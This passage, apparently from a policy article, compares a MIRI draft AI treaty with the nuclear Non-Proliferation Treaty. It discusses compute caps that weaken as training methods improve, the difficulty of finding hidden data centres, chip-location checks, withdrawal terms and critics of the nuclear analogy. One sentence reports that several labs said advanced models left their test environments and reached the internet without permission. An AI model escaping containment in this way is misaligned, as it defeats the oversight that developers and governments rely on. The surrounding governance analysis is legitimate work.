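| Suspected secret sites | Special inspections, very rarely requested | Access within 24 hours if a majority of the agency's council agrees, up to 20 times a year in each country |
| Changing the limits | Amendment, which has never happened | The agency's head can act at once for 30 days, after which the council must agree |
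| Response to a breach | Report to the Security Council, where five states have a veto | The council can call for sanctions, demand the surrender of chips or recommend the use of force |
| Leaving | Three months' notice | Twelve months' notice, and surrender of large clusters |

The draft takes several clauses almost directly from the NPT. It has unlimited duration and regular review conferences, though every three years rather than five. It lets a member leave if "extraordinary events" have jeopardized its supreme interests. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to any country outside the treaty, a rule that resembles the stricter export rule nuclear suppliers adopted in 1992.

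The NPT does not say where the "manufacture" of a nuclear weapon begins, which left governments arguing about what Iran's enrichment was for. Under the draft, any unauthorized training above the limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever its stated purpose. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report took the same approach to uranium in 1946, proposing that unauthorized mining be treated as a violation whatever the reason for it.

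The clause on force has no counterpart in the NPT. If a member has "credible evidence" that anyone is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the rules, it may sabotage or bomb the equipment as a last resort, even in a country that never joined. Other members promise not to retaliate, and the council reviews the attack afterwards. The clause relies on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter. But the Charter overrides other treaties, so the clause could not make lawful an attack that the Charter forbids. It also could not take away the rights of a country that had not signed.

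Letting each member decide when inspection has failed would also be a large practical risk for a treaty that depends on inspectors. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 over a weapons programme that no longer existed, and the attacks on Iran in 2025 ended the monitoring of its uranium.

### Why a fixed limit on computing would weaken

Since the 1970s, the IAEA has used 8 kg of plutonium as its benchmark for the amount needed to make a bomb, though a skilled designer may need less. The computing needed to train a model of a given ability, unlike the plutonium needed for a bomb, shrinks every year because researchers keep finding better methods and data.

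Suppose that it falls threefold a year, which is close to a published estimate for language models, though the estimates have wide margins. A treaty that caps training at 10<sup>25</sup> operations then weakens as follows:

| Years after signing | What the cap allows, in today's terms | Cap needed to keep the original effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 1.0 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| 1 | 3.0 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
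| 2 | 9.0 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 1.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 3.7 × 10<sup>23</sup> |

After three years, a developer could legally build a model that would take 2.7 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train today, well above the reporting threshold in President Biden's 2023 order. If bombs had improved at the same rate, the IAEA's 8 kg threshold for plutonium would have fallen to about 300 g in three years, and no reprocessing plant could measure its plutonium precisely enough to detect the loss of that amount.

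A treaty could start with a low cap to allow for this, but at threefold a year, even a cap set a hundred times lower than initially needed would last only a little over four years. MIRI's draft treaty therefore lets the agency lower the limits quickly. The limit on unregistered clusters would also have to fall, from 16 chips to less than one after three years. Inspectors would then have to track single chips, including those owned by universities and small firms.

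The other way to keep a cap effective is to slow the progress that weakens it, so the draft restricts research. The NPT did not try to do this, but the Baruch Plan would have given an international authority a monopoly on research into atomic explosives. Its task was easier because that research needed rare materials, whereas research on training methods needs some computing power but produces mostly ideas and code. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers scanning the work done on monitored chips for banned research. According to the paper, this could not stop people from developing a method in a secret data centre and using it there. Scanning could keep the method off the largest clusters if inspectors knew what to look for.

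### Finding secret data centres

Inspections of declared plants missed the secret programmes in Iraq, Libya and Syria, so finding undeclared computing is probably the most important test for an AI treaty. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposed agreements and find that the proposals focus less on this problem than on monitoring chips whose location is known. They expect this detection to be the first part of a treaty to fail as violations require less computing.

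Epoch AI, a research group, used public records and satellite images to find the buildings that hold about 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. It traced 15.7 million of the chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million are somewhere in China and the rest belong to smaller or unknown owners. Epoch looked only for large sites, so governments with spies and access to sales records should do better.

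Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but the draft requires sites to register if they have more than 16 of these chips. Running at half speed, a site with 10,000 chips could finish a banned run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations in just over two days, and a site with 100 chips, worth about $3 million, could finish it in less than eight months. The smaller site would look like an ordinary building and would leave nothing like the specks of enriched uranium that reveal a centrifuge plant.

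If the agency tracked all new chips from the factory, it would have to search for chips hidden from it only once, when the treaty began. The IAEA managed a similar task in South Africa with the government's help, but failed in North Korea because the government did not cooperate.

Much of the technical research does not address hidden sites. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), which names the NPT as a possible model for AI agreements, describes a way to record the data entering and leaving a cluster without relying on a processor that both sides trust. This method could solve one of the problems Baker identified, but the paper explicitly excludes undeclared computing.

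*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), a paper on American export controls, describes a way to check a chip's location by timing its replies to trusted servers. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 km of the server. The method is new and needs no inspector on site. It can show that a registered chip has left the country or stopped replying, but it cannot find unregistered chips. Governments could test it now on exported chips and use it later in a treaty, much as the IAEA inspected individual reactors before it inspected whole countries.

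The draft also relies on informers, who have revealed secret nuclear work in the past. A defector told the Americans about Iraq's enrichment machines, and an exiled opposition group exposed Iran's plant at Natanz. The NPT offers such people nothing, but the draft would protect them from punishment and promise them and their families asylum. Informers may be more useful for AI than they were for nuclear weapons, since many researchers change employers often and talk to colleagues abroad. A government could still hide its work by keeping its team small and isolated.

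More thorough inspection would also expose more secrets. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, argues that better AI makes this worse, because the same analysis that reveals a violation in a data centre's records can also reveal much about legitimate work there. He therefore examines a more limited agreement. The United States and China would declare their largest training runs in advance and let monitors confirm them, with no cap on size, so each would know what the other was building. This would appeal to a country that feared a surprise, but a country that expected a short lead to become permanent would have little reason to give its rival notice.

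How much doubt about compliance to accept would be a political choice. Daley points out that the numbers of inspections the United States and the Soviet Union proposed in 1963 for a test ban did not come from seismologists.

### Leaving, unequal terms and enforcement

North Korea left the NPT while in breach of it and kept its plutonium. To prevent a repeat, the draft would require a departing state to hand over or disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment during its year's notice. A government that was already cheating would probably refuse, but its refusal would be an obvious violation, and other governments would have a year to respond instead of the NPT's three months.

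Chips also go out of date and break down, whereas plutonium lasts for thousands of years. A country that left an AI treaty and kept its chips would therefore soon need suppliers again, but it could keep using its trained models, which do not wear out.

The draft would in practice favour the countries that already lead, although it looks fairer than the NPT because the same limits apply to everyone. American and Chinese companies could keep using models they had already trained with far more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations, while nobody else could build one. The day the treaty took effect would therefore work somewhat like the NPT's cut-off date of 1 January 1967. India refused that kind of arrangement in 1968 and could object to this one for the same reason.

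Members could normally buy AI chips from each other, but the agency would decide case by case whether they could buy chipmaking machines. Developing countries objected to much the same practice when nuclear suppliers began to "exercise restraint" in supplying enrichment plants.

On enforcement, the draft gives no country the kind of veto that has protected violators in the Security Council. The agency's council would have 15 members. The same five powers would hold permanent seats but have only one vote each, and eight votes would always be enough to order an inspection. Scher and colleagues would instead start with a council of only the United States and China, which could admit other countries later. This would put the countries that hold the power in charge and speed up decisions, but each could presumably block action against itself.

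Neither arrangement would make enforcement automatic. The IAEA's Board "shall" report any state it finds in non-compliance, but it avoided making a finding against South Korea, and after it found Iran in non-compliance in June 2025, it waited until September 2026 to report the country. Under the draft, the council only "can" act on a violation, so governments that wanted to spare an ally could do so even more easily.

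### The case against the nuclear comparison

Some critics think nuclear technology is the wrong model for an AI treaty. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, argue that AI differs from nuclear technology in how widely people use it, how hard its ingredients are to withhold, and the kind of advantage it brings. They describe the non-proliferation system as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that others can't get without them.

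Critics are right that limits on AI would sacrifice more than limits on nuclear technology, because AI has more general uses. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and most countries can do without it, while AI is useful to nearly every business and government office. Supporters of a treaty reply that they would restrict only the largest training runs and leave everyday use alone. That is a fair answer while the size threshold is high, but it gets weaker each time the agency has to lower it.

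Horowitz and Kahn also point out that smugglers have brought large numbers of Nvidia chips into China, and they expect Chinese firms to learn to make equivalents. In this respect chips are more like nuclear technology than they suggest, since uranium ore is common and Pakistan and North Korea both learned to enrich it. Nuclear export controls mostly delayed proliferation, which was still valuable. Chip controls would bring a shorter delay, because the amount of computing needed to match a given model keeps falling, while enrichment remains difficult 80 years after Oak Ridge.

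Their last argument is that a country either has a nuclear weapon or does not, while AI is useful in degrees. This oversimplifies the nuclear case, since Iran gained bargaining power from a stock of enriched uranium without having a bomb. The point about AI matters more for drafting a treaty. No line separates dangerous models from harmless ones the way a nuclear test separates nuclear-armed states from others, so any threshold will be partly arbitrary.

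In September 2026 the magazine *Foreign Affairs* published a broader criticism, which the Azerbaijani site Minval Politika carries in Russian. The article argues that admirers of the nuclear system give it too much credit, because American pressure stopped South Korea and Taiwan from getting a bomb and most states determined to have one got it. It adds that governments built nuclear weapons and still control them, while private companies build AI and move faster than regulators. A Romanian summary, Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, stresses that people can copy, transfer and adapt AI models, which they cannot do with bomb material.

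*The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) compares an American president's sole authority to order a nuclear launch with the power of the heads of private AI companies to release a model that others could misuse on a large scale. Gibbons thinks the comparison is a useful warning against leaving such decisions to one person, but she also quotes the *Foreign Affairs* article's view that nuclear weapons have "no comparable analog" to releasing a powerful tool to the public.

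Private ownership of AI companies is less of an obstacle to inspection than it might seem. In 1967, West German and Japanese companies worried that nuclear inspections would expose their trade secrets, but IAEA inspectors have worked in private plants for decades. The government agrees to the treaty and passes laws that require its companies to comply. A bigger difficulty is that governments may not want to restrain AI companies on which their economies and armed forces increasingly depend.

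The critics' argument about copying is stronger. Plutonium can be in only one place at a time, and inspectors can seal it in a container. A model with a trillion parameters fits on a portable disk, and once someone publishes it, no agency can recall it. Hatz notes that even leading advocates of chip controls accept that nuclear history has no parallel to this problem. Inspectors could make it harder to run a stolen model for millions of users, which takes many chips, but not for a few users.

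The *Foreign Affairs* article also says that AI has had no event like Hiroshima to turn fear into political action. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have reported that advanced models left their test environments and reached the internet without permission. The incidents alarmed officials in Washington, but they were remote from most people's lives and caused no large-scale damage. A shared shock would probably help, though Hiroshima alone did not produce a treaty, and the NPT came 23 years later.

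Hatz replies to the critics that comparing two very different technologies can still be useful, because it shows which methods will not carry over. That is a good defence of studying nuclear history, but it does not show that a treaty on chips would work.

One of the works she reviews raises a harder problem for such a treaty. It argues that the NPT became possible only once Washington and Moscow could each destroy the other and both wanted to stop anyone else from getting the bomb. The NPT let them keep building their own weapons, but the MIRI drafts would require the United States and China to stop first and to admit inspectors to their most valuable data centres. American and Soviet inspections of each other's missiles are a closer precedent for this than anything under the NPT.

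In the podcast *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI at home is more urgent than international agreements, but the two tasks overlap more than this suggests. IAEA inspectors start from each country's own accounts of its nuclear material, and an AI agency would likewise need governments that already knew who owned the chips in their countries.
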